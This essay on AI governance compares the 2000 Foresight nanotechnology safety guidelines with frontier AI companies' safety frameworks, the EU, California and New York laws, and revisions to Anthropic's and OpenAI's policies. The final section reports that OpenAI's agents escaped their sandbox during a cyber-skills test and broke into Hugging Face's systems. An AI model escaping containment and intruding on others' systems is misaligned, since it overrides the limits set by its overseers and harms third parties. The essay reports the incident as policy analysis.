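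They had more immediate worries. Mondaq's *Nanotechnology the road to a bright future is filled with potholes*, a legal commentary, reports that Senator James Jeffords opened the meeting by telling the industry, "You will be regulated." He predicted that at least one congressional committee would pass safety legislation within four years. The commentary describes regulatory concerns about workers, consumers and the environment, but not about replicators. These concerns applied to companies already selling nanomaterials. Congress had enacted no general safety law for nanotechnology by 2010.

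No organisation appears to have formally adopted the guidelines. Jacobstein names none in version 6, although he thanks a long list of individual commentators. The only known endorsement by a company is Zyvex's statement of support in 2000. A small laboratory may have adopted the guidelines without leaving a record, but the institute would have had reason to announce adoption by a major funder, and it never did.

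### AI companies as their own addressees

The developers of advanced AI models exist, so they can write rules for themselves. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024.

A few days later, the British and South Korean governments hosted an AI summit in Seoul, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. The companies could take advice from their governments and others, but each chose its own thresholds.

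In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in December 2025. All twelve had signed the Seoul commitments, though Magic and NVIDIA did so after the summit. By that count, eight of the twenty signatories had no framework ten months after the deadline. METR's list leaves out the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute with its own framework. The number of companies may have risen since, partly because some governments now require large developers to publish frameworks.

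Twelve is far more than the Foresight guidelines achieved, but the comparison is not quite fair because the Seoul companies already had models and customers, and two governments were watching to see who would sign. The companies also agreed only to write rules, whereas the Monterey group asked others to accept rules it had already written.

### Outsiders and insiders as authors

Outsiders can write strict rules because they have no product to delay. If a safe design costs twice as much as a dangerous one, a company, unlike an independent scientist, has a reason to look for a definition of "safe" that covers the cheaper design.

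The Monterey authors were only partly independent in this sense. Several of them wanted MNT built, Merkle was working for Zyvex when the guidelines came out, and Jacobstein hoped to prevent reflexive regulation. People who hope to see an industry grow have some interest in mild rules even before the industry exists. Outside opponents could also have written the rules. Khushf mentions the ETC Group, an environmental organisation that wanted the research halted. It would probably have written stricter rules, and nanotechnologists would have been even less likely to adopt them.

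As an insider, an AI company can postpone a release, pay for tests and restrict access to a model without asking anyone's permission. It also knows things about the model that an outsider would have to guess. But it decides what counts as dangerous, runs the test and interprets the result, as Anthropic did when it judged that its own lapses posed minimal risk. Even honest people can misjudge an unclear result when they know that one reading allows the launch and the other delays it.

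A weak rule that many developers follow can do more good than a strict one that almost nobody follows. Suppose, using invented figures, that an outsider's rule would prevent 90 per cent of the harm from any developer who followed it, but the developers who do so account for only 1 per cent of the total harm. The rule prevents 0.9 per cent of the total. If the insiders' own rules prevent only 20 per cent of the harm from the developers they cover, but those developers account for 60 per cent of the total, the rules prevent 12 per cent of the total. In this example, the insiders' rules would do more good than the outsider's as long as they prevented more than 1.5 per cent of the harm from the developers they cover.

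The calculation changes if the weak rule gets in the way of a better one. If legislators see company frameworks and drop a law that would have prevented half the harm, the frameworks have made things worse. An average is also misleading when one accident could cause a catastrophe. Jacobstein argues similarly in version 6 that a ban that is 99.99 per cent effective still leaves the technology to the 0.01 per cent who evade it. Voluntary frameworks likewise don't cover developers who decline to write one, and those developers may well be the most careless.

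Outsiders and insiders can also divide the work. METR helped develop the idea of these frameworks before most companies had one, and in Seoul the governments agreed on an outline that the companies then filled in. This division would be more useful if outsiders also wrote the test, since companies have the most reason to make that part easy, though someone would still have to persuade or compel the company to take the test.

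### Addressees who exist before the developer

When nobody is building a technology yet, safety rules can address people who will later supply something the builder needs, such as money, materials or recognition. The table lists four such addressees and, for each, a rule they could have adopted in 2000. The rules are illustrations, and nobody is known to have proposed them in this form.

| Addressee | Possible rule | What it would miss |
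|---|---|---|
| Research funder | No money for building a self-copying device until the applicant shows that it cannot copy itself in nature | Private and secret projects |
| Journal | Authors who report such a device must explain how they stop it from copying | Unpublished work, and devices built before the paper |
| Supplier | Sell specialised parts only to laboratories that accept the safety rules | Devices made from common materials |
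| Standards body | Define a replicator and specify a test for containment | Anyone whom no contract or law obliges to use the standard |

A funder can act earliest because it decides before the work begins. A company can play this role as well as a government. Stephen Harper of Intel told the March 2005 workshop that the company asked its university suppliers, and the nanotechnology start-ups it was investing in, to follow its environmental, health and safety standards. Intel could ask this because they wanted its business or investment.

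The Foresight group could have tried the same thing on a small scale. The Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, which co-sponsored the Monterey workshop, could have made its support for nanotechnology research conditional on following the guidelines. The Foresight Institute ran the field's oldest series of conferences and awarded the annual Feynman Prize, so it could have asked speakers and prizewinners to declare their support for the guidelines. These steps would have bound few people, but they would have started a list of those who accepted the guidelines. Neither organisation is known to have taken them.

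Journals act later, but in a small field they can reach many of the right people. Merkle's 1997 design for a factory and the 2004 paper by Phoenix and Drexler both appeared in *Nanotechnology*. An editor there could have asked anyone proposing a self-copying machine to include a paragraph on containment. Authors would probably have complied, since adding a paragraph is easier than finding another journal, but the request would not have affected a company that kept its designs secret.

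Suppliers are most useful when a dangerous project needs something that few firms sell. For example, several companies that make DNA to order formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009, and its members check both the sequences ordered and the customers. In 2000 nobody could identify the equivalent suppliers for a replicator. Jacobstein observed that governments can partly control nuclear technology by limiting access to fissionable material, whereas mature nanotechnology could use carbon, which is readily available. Makers of scanning probe microscopes could have vetted their customers, but nearly all of those customers were doing harmless research.

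The institute did try working through a standards body. In July 2005 it joined the American group that advises the International Organization for Standardization on nanotechnology. Forrest joined the working group on measurement, then moved to the one on terminology, where he referred his colleagues to Drexler's definition of nanosystems. A separate working group dealt with health, safety and the environment. The Foresight Institute called the process "glacial".

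A small nonprofit had a better chance there than in Congress, because few companies were competing for seats. Vicki Colvin of Rice University told the March workshop that most companies could not see how standards related to their profits, so academics would do much of the work. But writing a standard also requires having something to measure. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers had agreed on methods for testing the electrical properties of carbon nanotubes while the market was still young, because laboratories already had nanotubes to test.

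A clause in federal grant conditions was probably the best choice for MNT in 2000. It would have imposed almost no burden until someone applied for money to build a replicator, and chemists working on catalysts would not have had to sign anything. Because funding agencies regularly reissue their grant conditions, they could also have kept the clause in force after the Foresight Institute stopped revising the guidelines.

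## Making the rules bind

A condition in a research grant binds a laboratory because the funder can stop paying. In version 3.7 of its guidelines, the Foresight Institute proposed other kinds of pressure and compared them with how society regulates driving, by making cars safer, holding drivers legally responsible and requiring them to buy insurance. Those measures work because drivers, courts and police already exist and insurers have records of millions of crashes, but at the time molecular nanotechnology (MNT) had no developers to insure, sue or inspect.

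### Insurance and legal liability

One development principle suggests insurance discounts for developers who certify that they follow the guidelines. An insurer can afford a discount if compliant companies cost it less, which it normally learns from past claims. Suppose, with invented figures, that one nanotechnology company in 100 makes a claim each year, and that following the rules lowers the rate to 0.8 in 100. That would justify a discount of about 20 per cent. The insurer would need about 35,000 company-years of records from each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Roughly 800 companies were then involved in nanotechnology in the United States. If that many had bought policies and half of them had followed the rules, collecting the records would have taken nearly 90 years, and for replicators there were no claims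 to record.

Insurers sometimes cover a new danger without such records. When American companies began to build nuclear power stations in the 1950s, private insurers offered up to $60 million of liability cover, and Congress added a government guarantee of $500 million in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. But those insurers had reactors to inspect and customers who needed policies. MNT developers had no machines to insure, so a discount gave them no incentive.

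Legal liability was closer to being ready, because courts could already award damages against a company that harmed people, whether or not it had signed the guidelines. Judges often consider a field's published standards when deciding whether a company was careless, so they might eventually have given the guidelines some weight even if no one had adopted them. The claimant would still have had to identify the company responsible and prove that its machine caused the harm. The clauses on traceability and audit trails would have made this easier, but only against developers who had followed them.

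Liability is also a weak deterrent when the possible damage is much greater than the company's assets. Suppose a company with $50 million in assets has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $10 million a year, but since the company cannot pay more than it owns, its expected loss is only $5,000 a year. On financial grounds, it would refuse to spend $1 million a year on precautions, even if they removed the danger completely.

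Compulsory insurance narrows this gap. If the company had to carry $1 billion of cover, its insurer would expect to pay $100,000 a year and would have good reason to ask about precautions before setting the premium. Joy's proposal to require insurance, which the Foresight Institute describes as "closing the economic incentives loop", was therefore stronger than the discount the drafters adopted. No insurer could cover the loss of the biosphere, though, and even in this example insurance would not have been enough, because the precautions cost ten times the insurer's expected payout.

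### Access to technology and markets

Under another clause, willingness to self-regulate should be a condition of access to advanced forms of the technology. This requires a supplier who can refuse customers. There was none in 2000, and even a later one would have found it hard to make a refusal last. A molecular factory could make the parts for another factory, so one customer who broke the agreement could supply everyone the first supplier had turned away. If ten companies had such factories and each had a 5 per cent chance per year of leaking the technology, the chance of ten years without a leak would be

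0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006

or about 0.6 per cent.

The drafters also wanted anyone who refused to follow responsible guidelines to be at a "competitive disadvantage" in access to intellectual property, technology and markets. A patent holder can refuse to license a patent, but a US patent normally lasts only 20 years from filing. Any patent filed when version 3.7 appeared in June 2000 would have expired by mid-2020, when there was still no factory it could apply to.

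Governments or large customers could instead refuse to buy from developers who broke the rules. Such a boycott works if the lost sales are worth more than the cost of compliance. If compliance took 10 per cent of a company's profits, losing buyers who provided only 5 per cent of those profits would not persuade it to comply. The drafters also warned that adding MNT to existing weapons treaties might harm only "the U.S. and other rule following nations".

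### Certification and random inspection

For future versions, the drafters suggested laboratory certification and random inspections. They accepted that enforcement would be imperfect but thought that "the deterrent effect of unpredictable inspection", combined with swift penalties, might be better than the alternatives. For a developer who cares only about money, inspection deters cheating if

chance of inspection × chance of noticing the breach × penalty > gain from cheating

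If inspectors visit 5 per cent of laboratories each year and notice 80 per cent of breaches, a laboratory that cheats has a 4 per cent chance of being caught that year. To deter cheating, the penalty then has to be more than 25 times the gain.

In 2000 no one had the authority to impose penalties or the legal right to enter a laboratory and look for replicators. A certifier would also have needed a standard with a pass mark. Random inspections would have required a list of laboratories building replicators, and no laboratory was building them.

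In version 6, Jacobstein argued that professional ethics, soft law and cultural norms are "at least as effective" as hard law in preventing unsafe practices. He called soft law a first line of defence but accepted that safety laws are sometimes appropriate. His evidence was the NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA, which he presented under the heading "Successful Precedent".

### The NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA

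The NIH issued those guidelines in 1976, following the Asilomar conference. They sorted experiments by risk and matched each level with physical precautions. For some experiments, biologists also had to use weakened bacteria. One approved strain of *E. coli* could not grow without chemicals that the human gut does not supply. The artificial "vitamins" in the Foresight guidelines rely on the same idea, but the NIH could demand evidence that it worked. It required that no more than one cell in 100 million be able to perpetuate the inserted DNA under laboratory conditions that simulated the outside world.

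Universities and other research institutions set up biosafety committees to review the work. An institution that took NIH money for recombinant DNA research had to apply the guidelines to all such research on its premises, including projects with other sponsors. It could lose the money if it broke the rules. In 1981 the NIH took some grants away from Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, because he had treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without the required approval.

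The voluntary submissions from private laboratories are evidence for self-regulation, but those laboratories also had reason to fear stricter rules if they ignored the voluntary ones. In 1977 Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the guidelines compulsory for every laboratory in the city, and members of Congress introduced bills to do the same nationally.

The Foresight guidelines also note that the NIH progressively relaxed its guidelines, and conclude that those rules achieved their intended effect. Recombinant organisms are not known to have caused the epidemics that some biologists had feared. The rules may have helped, but the organisms may also have been less dangerous than people thought. Either way, biologists could learn from a growing number of experiments which precautions they could drop.

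The NIH case therefore does not show that a code with no funder behind it will change anyone's behaviour.

### Voluntary reporting by nanomaterial companies

Nanomaterial manufacturers provide a better test of voluntary rules, because they had products on sale and governments could write to them. Between 2006 and 2009, Britain and the United States both asked these companies to report what they were making and what they knew about its safety.

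The Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) created the British scheme. In its summary of a public consultation, Defra (2006) explained that there was very little evidence on the risks of engineered nanoscale materials, and that reports from companies would help to decide what controls were appropriate. To make reporting easy, Defra let companies respond electronically, by post or in person, allowed them to leave parts of the form blank and did not require new animal tests. It promised to keep the data confidential unless the owner agreed to release it. The scheme had no minimum production volume and was open to universities as well as companies.

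Some of the 37 people and organisations that replied to the consultation wanted reporting to be compulsory from the start, so that the results would be representative. Several environmental and other civil society groups went further, wanting to keep free nanomaterials out of the environment until the risks had been assessed. Defra answered that it did not have "sufficient evidence on which to justify a mandatory reporting scheme". But the scheme's purpose was to collect the missing evidence, and companies with worrying results had the most reason to stay out.

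The scheme opened in September 2006 for two years. "It is critical that as many companies and organizations as possible get involved," the minister Lord Rooker said in Chemistry World's *UK Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs launches voluntary reporting scheme*. By April 2007 Defra had six submissions and believed that others were on the way, according to *Few Submissions Made Under UK’s Voluntary Reporting Scheme* (Bergeson, 2007). An official advisory committee reviewed the scheme that July and recommended better guidance to increase participation. *DEFRA Will Publish Revised VRS Guidance* (Bergeson, 2007) reported a total of nine submissions by October. The total was still nine the following May, when Defra was paying for a telephone survey to learn more about the companies, according to *DEFRA Posts Sixth Quarterly Report on the Voluntary Reporting Scheme* (Bergeson, 2008).

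The UK's voluntary reporting scheme for nanomaterials received 13 submissions in total. The UK Government (2009) reported this figure in its reply to the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, an independent advisory body that had called for mandatory reporting. The Royal Society's *S&T Committee (Lords): Nanotechnologies and food* also recommended mandatory reporting. Ministers agreed that they needed more information but had not decided how to get it. They said they would reconsider a mandatory scheme if they tried a revised voluntary one and industry did not respond.

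The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opened its Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program in January 2008, after more than two years of public meetings and expert advice. It had two parts. In the Basic Program, companies would send in whatever information they already had, preferably within six months. In the In-Depth Program, they would help plan and pay for new safety tests. The agency approached more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations, and its staff spoke about the program at over 30 meetings.

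By the six-month deadline, 16 companies and associations had reported on 91 materials. According to EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009), this had risen to 29 companies and associations and 123 materials by December 2008. Only four companies had joined the In-Depth Program. Many submissions described a material's properties and uses, but very few included studies of its toxicity or of what happens to it in the environment.

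EPA knew of no complete list of nanomaterials on the market, so to find out what was missing it compared the submissions with a commercial database of nanomaterials and a research centre's inventory of consumer products. Judging from these sources, companies were probably selling nanoscale versions of 91 existing chemicals. The programme had received reports on 28 of them, and for 13 of those the reports covered only research materials. Counting different sizes and forms of the same chemical as separate materials, EPA estimated that about 90 per cent of the nanomaterials likely to be on sale had gone unreported.

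That estimate is rough. The databases included cosmetics and pesticides, which the agency regulates under other laws or not at all, and the compilers had not checked whether every "nano" product contained a nanomaterial. They had also missed some materials that companies reported to the agency. But unless the error was very large, coverage was still poor.

The agency called the programme a success because it had learned things it would not otherwise have learned in a year. It also concluded that "most companies are not inclined to voluntarily test their nanoscale materials". A company that tests its product bears the whole cost and may discover a reason for regulators to restrict it, while its competitors can read the published results for free. Outreach and a deadline may help explain why the American programme attracted more companies than the British one, but they did not change the incentive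 not to test.

Existing law had done better with new chemicals, because companies must notify the agency before they manufacture one. Since January 2005 the agency had received more than fifty such notices for nanomaterials, including carbon nanotubes. In some cases it required protective gloves and respirators, limited releases into the environment or ordered tests. The voluntary programme also helped the agency find several companies that should have filed notices.

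At the end of its interim report, EPA said it planned to consider compulsory reporting and testing. Eight years later, in January 2017, it issued a one-time reporting rule for nanomaterials. *Settling into the midstream* (Bosso, 2016) helps to explain the delay. Bosso, a political scientist, reviewed nearly 90 papers on nanotechnology governance and argued that American regulators were still relying on laws written for chemicals some forty years earlier. He thought fundamental reform was unlikely without a perceived crisis, because the organised interests could not agree on what to change.

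France made reporting compulsory in 2013. Anyone who makes, imports or distributes at least 100 grams of a nanomaterial in a year has to declare it, or risk a fine of up to €3,000 and a further daily penalty. Hundreds of companies reported in the first year. France and Britain have economies of similar size, so the 13 British responses were probably far from complete.

A compulsory register does not make a product safe. A review published by BMUV, Germany's environment ministry, describes how analysts used the French register to estimate how much of 188 materials would reach the air, soil, water and waste across Europe. They had to make so many assumptions that the review gives the results only as high, medium, low or zero. The first stage of the work did not consider toxicity. Officials learned from the register which materials companies were using, but they still had to decide which uses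 to allow.

### From AI company frameworks to law

AI companies also began with voluntary promises, and legislators have since made some of those promises legally binding. The table compares three of the laws.

| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | AI Act, with a code of practice | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
| Main duty | Assess and reduce systemic risks; signatories of the code give regulators a framework | Publish a framework and follow it | Publish a framework and report serious incidents |
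| Start | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Maximum fine | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

Companies can choose whether to sign the European code of practice, but they must comply with the AI Act behind it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that a developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk can show that it complies with the act by signing the code. Signatories must supply the EU's AI Office with a framework that meets specified criteria for managing risk. A company may refuse to sign, as Meta did in July 2025, but it then has to show the regulator in some other way that it has met its legal duties. This legal backing gives the code a practical advantage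 that the Foresight guidelines never had.

California's law applies in full to companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must describe how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. A company can change its framework, but after a material change it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, though what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

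For a company with $20 billion in annual sales, the maximum European fine would be $600 million, whereas the maximum for a single violation in California would be $1 million, or 0.005 per cent of sales. Delaying a major model by a day could easily cost the company more than the California fine. That fine may still matter if violations add up, or if the finding damages the company's reputation or is used against it in another lawsuit.

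In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill that would have forbidden large developers to deploy a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law closer to California's.

### What the companies had promised

A law that makes companies follow their own frameworks is only as demanding as the frameworks themselves. Stelling and colleagues, working at the nonprofit SaferAI, examined the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one after the Seoul summit. They scored each framework on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company received 0 for a criterion it did not mention and 100 per cent for meeting the highest possible standard. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

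The researchers grouped the criteria into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. Anthropic's overall score, for example, was

(26 + 21 + 41 + 49) ÷ 4 ≈ 34 per cent

This was the highest of the twelve scores. OpenAI scored 33 per cent, the median was 18, and Cohere scored lowest at 8. A company that adopted the best provision from any of the frameworks on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. Much of the weakness therefore cannot be explained by a lack of known methods, because a competitor had already promised to do better.

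The companies did best on rules for deciding whether to go ahead with a model, where ten of the twelve scored at least 50 per cent. They did much worse on letting others check those decisions. Seven said nothing about internal audit, and none promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, promised annual external audits of its compliance. Anthropic promised an outside review about once a year, but only of whether it had followed its procedures, not whether the procedures had reduced the risk.

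These scores are based on documents, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without the customary report. The method also gives a company credit for having a threshold, whether or not the threshold is in the right place. A framework that allowed the release of a very dangerous model could score well if it set out its reasoning, tests and decision-makers in enough detail.

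Other researchers have ranked the companies differently. AI Lab Watch, which also considers what companies do outside their frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent, while Stelling and colleagues gave them 20 and 21. Stelling and colleagues published their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check the disagreements. They also disclosed that SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which came third.

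The low totals partly reflect a demanding benchmark taken from industries with decades of practice. They also apply to only one period. The study covers Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. The new version dropped the company's commitment to pause development if safeguards were inadequate.

### Publishing a framework and meeting a standard

A duty to publish a framework does not require a company to reach a stated level of safety. Suppose a company publishes a policy of releasing a model when its leaders judge the remaining risk acceptable. If they make that judgement before release, the company has probably kept its promise, however dangerous the model is. California requires more detail, including how the company sets its thresholds, but lets the company choose them.

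Fining companies for breaking their own rules may encourage them to write vague ones. Anthropic missed a deadline under its first policy, but a company that promises to test its models "as appropriate" could hardly miss one. Stelling and colleagues would give that company a lower score, but it would be less likely to be fined. Legislators can reduce this problem by specifying what a framework must contain, as the European code does in some detail.

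The European act requires developers to reduce systemic risks as well as describe them, but it does not say how much risk may remain. Under the code, each company proposes its own criteria for acceptable risk and justifies them to the AI Office. The frameworks that Stelling and colleagues read gave regulators few usable criteria. All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition.

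Aviation has a rule of the stricter kind. Regulators expect a catastrophic failure in a large passenger aircraft to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can test an aircraft for that long, so engineers combine the measured failure rates of its parts. For example, if three independent systems each fail once in a thousand hours, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours.

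An AI model has no comparable parts with known failure rates, and safeguards trained on similar data may all fail on the same request. A legislator who wanted to set a level of safety now would have to choose something evaluators can measure, such as the share of dangerous requests that get past a model's safeguards in a test the company has neither written nor seen. Even a strict limit on that share would cover only the kinds of misuse the evaluators thought to include.

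## Applying and revising the rules when the capability arrives

The Monterey group never had to apply its guidelines, because nobody built a replicator. In 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI also wrote rules for abilities that their models did not yet have, but they did have to apply them. By 2026, each company had models near or beyond the limits it had set. Both also changed their rules as the models improved, so anyone checking whether they kept their promises has to know which version was in force.

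### Anthropic reaches its first threshold

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, matched levels of dangerous ability with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The company defined in detail ASL-2, for the models of the time, and ASL-3, for the next level of dangerous ability. It deliberately left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because, as it later explained, safeguards were harder to specify for models several generations away.

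To fill the gap, Anthropic had promised to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below, which would have kept the rules one level ahead of the models. It withdrew this promise in March 2025, arguing in its record of changes that dangerous abilities do not come in neat groups. It said it would instead reconsider all its thresholds whenever it moved to stricter safeguards.

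Anthropic made that move within two months, releasing Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May 2025. The most important safeguards were classifiers, separate programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic also strengthened its protections against theft of the model. It had not established that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but could no longer rule it out, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution.

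Eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to meet. Under the earlier text, the only insiders the company did not have to stop were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The new text extended that exemption to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the harm it feared required many people to have an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to result from a trick that defeats the safeguards than from theft by an employee. This argument is plausible, but an outsider cannot tell whether it or the approaching deadline prompted the change.

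In a February 2026 review of the policy, Anthropic counted ASL-3 as a success. Anthropic said the need to comply had pushed its staff to build better classifiers at a reasonable cost to the company. It also credited the policy with encouraging other companies, some of which had since added similar classifiers.

### A trial that did not settle the question

In the same review, however, Anthropic said it had found the thresholds themselves "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the results did not show that the risk was high either, because a model that answers questions well may still be of little use to a beginner in a laboratory.

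Anthropic therefore supported a trial with real laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the trial, in which researchers randomly divided 153 beginners into two groups between June and August 2025. One group could use AI models and the other had only the internet. Both attempted five laboratory tasks that together modelled a procedure for constructing viruses. The researchers had registered their plan in advance.

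In the AI group, 4 of 77 people completed the core procedure, compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group. The difference could easily be chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly on growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded against 55 per cent, but even that difference fell just short of statistical significance. When the researchers pooled the data afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

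So few people finished the procedure that the trial could have detected only a very large effect on completion. With groups of this size, the models would have had to raise the completion rate from under 7 per cent to about 22 per cent for the trial to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. The pooled estimate also has a wide range, from AI slightly hindering the beginners to more than doubling their chances of success. Anthropic's threshold refers to models that "significantly help" people with basic training, and this result is compatible with a model above or below that threshold.

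The trial also shows that testing can lag behind model releases. Its results appeared in February 2026, about six months after the last participants finished, and Anthropic had released more capable models by then. A faster test would provide less evidence about real laboratory work, and a larger trial would take even longer.

A developer can solve this problem for itself by treating an unclear result as if the model had crossed the threshold, provided the safeguards are practical, but this does not persuade anyone else. Anthropic had hoped to use a crossed threshold to persuade governments and competitors to act together, but its own uncertainty weakened the case.

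### The end of the promise to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. In earlier versions, the company had publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 dropped this commitment, which had implied a pause if the safeguards were not ready.

Anthropic's main argument is that it faces a collective action problem, in which a step that would help if every company took it may do harm if only one does. If Anthropic stopped while others continued, it argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

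Some invented figures show what the argument needs. Suppose a careful company's models have a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe over some period, and a careless rival's have a 5 per cent chance. If both continue, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (0.98 × 0.95) = 0.069

or 6.9 per cent. If the careful company pauses, its own 2 per cent disappears. The pause therefore makes the world safer unless it raises the rival's chance above 6.9 per cent. That could happen if the rival gained money and customers, or if it had depended on safety research that the careful company could no longer do. But it might not happen, and a pause could even make the rival or a government more cautious. Anthropic gave reasons for expecting the harm without estimating its size.

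The company had practical reasons too. Governments, especially the US government, had been slow to act on AI safety. Some of the protections required at higher safety levels might also be more than any one company could provide. A RAND report had called the highest of its five security standards, meant to stop priority operations by the most capable states, "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

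Holden Karnofsky, who had argued for if-then commitments in 2024, led the work on version 3.0 and defended it in a blog post. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI, reports that he called the move away from implied promises to pause the biggest change in the new policy. He stressed how much work ASL-3 had taken and did not expect sufficient regulation. Another argument for the rewrite was that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger huge costs or a halt.

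This incentive is real, but it affects any rule under which a company judges whether it must do something expensive. One remedy is to remove the expense, and another is to let someone else make the judgement. Anthropic has adopted the second to a small extent by requiring outside review of its new Risk Reports, which set out the dangers of its models and its reasons for going ahead. But it requires this review only in narrow circumstances, chiefly when a report covers a model that can automate AI research and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version.

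Williams and Freund point out that the old promise was never absolute. In 2023 a footnote allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for imminent catastrophe. The second version extended this to cases where a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it could weaken if others lagged behind, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if others do so or if it has a clear lead.

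They disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They thought Anthropic had three choices: pause and fall behind, keep the promise and then use the exception, or drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the last. But they also thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because a report admitting high risk would cause much less alarm than a broken promise. They worried that other companies would weaken their own frameworks without adding anything in return. They also wrote that Anthropic would "effectively be grading its own homework", since it sets its own goals and assesses its own progress.

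In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz is more critical of the strategy behind the policy. Anthropic says it wants a "race to the top", in which it shows that responsible practices are possible and competitors copy them. Mowshowitz objects that the company is also racing to build superintelligence and so encourages its competitors to do the same. If the practices they copy are still "woefully inadequate", as he believes, they don't make up for the added competition. He adds that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, admits that a company can set such an example from second place. This weakens the collective action argument, because Anthropic might keep its influence even if it lost its lead by pausing.

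Anthropic must still delay in some cases. If it has, or is about to have, a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it must hold back until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic must match those measures before continuing. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it has not promised to.

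The rewrite also removed all references to cyber operations. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may have thought such operations unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Earlier versions had only listed them as a subject under assessment, so Anthropic did not drop a firm commitment. But within months, cyber capability led to the most serious test yet of the rules of Anthropic's main competitor.

### OpenAI's two rules for Critical models

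OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in December 2023 and replaced it in April 2025. Both versions have a top level called Critical, but the consequences of reaching it differ.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI grades | Risk, before and after safeguards, as low, medium, high or critical | Capability, as High or Critical |
| Condition for further development | Risk after safeguards is high or lower | Adequate safeguards are in place during development |
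| Condition for release | Risk after safeguards is medium or lower | Safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm |

Under the 2023 rule, OpenAI had to grade the risk that remained after its safeguards, and could release a model only if the grade was medium or lower. Under the 2025 rule, its leaders decide whether the safeguards are sufficient. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because OpenAI assigned the grades itself, but a published grade would at least have given critics a specific claim to dispute.

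The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reported that the 2025 version also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would announce any adjustment publicly. Anthropic had written a similar exception six months earlier, so by spring 2025 each company could cite the other's conduct as a reason to relax its own requirements.

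In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit "zero-day" flaws of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. Zero-day flaws are ones the software's makers do not yet know about. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

### The breach during testing

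OpenAI's rules focused mostly on release, when protections against misuse were required. But in July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents caused harm before release, during a test of cyber skills. They escaped from their sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. No customer was involved, and OpenAI had not yet designated any model as Critical.

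At the time, OpenAI did not monitor all such runs. It later said that safeguards it already used in its products, but had not applied at this stage, would have prevented the breach.

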